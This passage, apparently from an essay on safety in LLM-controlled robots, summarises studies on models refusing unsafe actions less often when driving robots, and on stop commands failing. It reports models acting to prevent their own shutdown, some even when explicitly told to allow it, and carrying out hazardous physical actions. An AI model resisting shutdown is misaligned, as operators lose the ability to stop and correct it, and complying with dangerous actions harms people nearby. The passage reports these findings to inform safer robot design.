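A model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to what it will refuse when it controls a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models five unsafe instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real two-armed robot, they refused in 18% of the 612 trials where they directed the grippers' position and in 41% of the 252 trials where they set the joint angles.

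The most common reason was that a model misidentified an object and so missed the danger. In other cases it identified the object correctly but didn't work out the consequences, or understood the action and went ahead. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started its task, which suggests that the models rarely checked again as the scene became clearer. Each task had only one wording, so the exact rates may not hold for other orders. Still, a designer who relies on the model to apply the fifth condition, permissibility, is relying on its ability to identify objects as well as on its values.

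Stop commands can also fail. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, and that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports that, in tests without robots, the behaviour depended on the model and on the clarity and placement of the instruction.

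The cause is in dispute. According to BlueDot, researchers at Google DeepMind attributed the behaviour to ambiguous instructions, not self-preservation. Clearer wording reduced the behaviour, which partly supports their explanation, but Schlatter found that some models interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. Either cause could keep an operator from stopping a robot.

Making a model more sceptical of stop commands is also risky. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) found that, in simulation, instructions which made models respond less to false stop commands also made them respond less to real hazards. If an authenticated stop signal goes straight to the motor controller, the model does not have to judge the command. For the robots carrying the beam, the controller would also need a program for lowering it.
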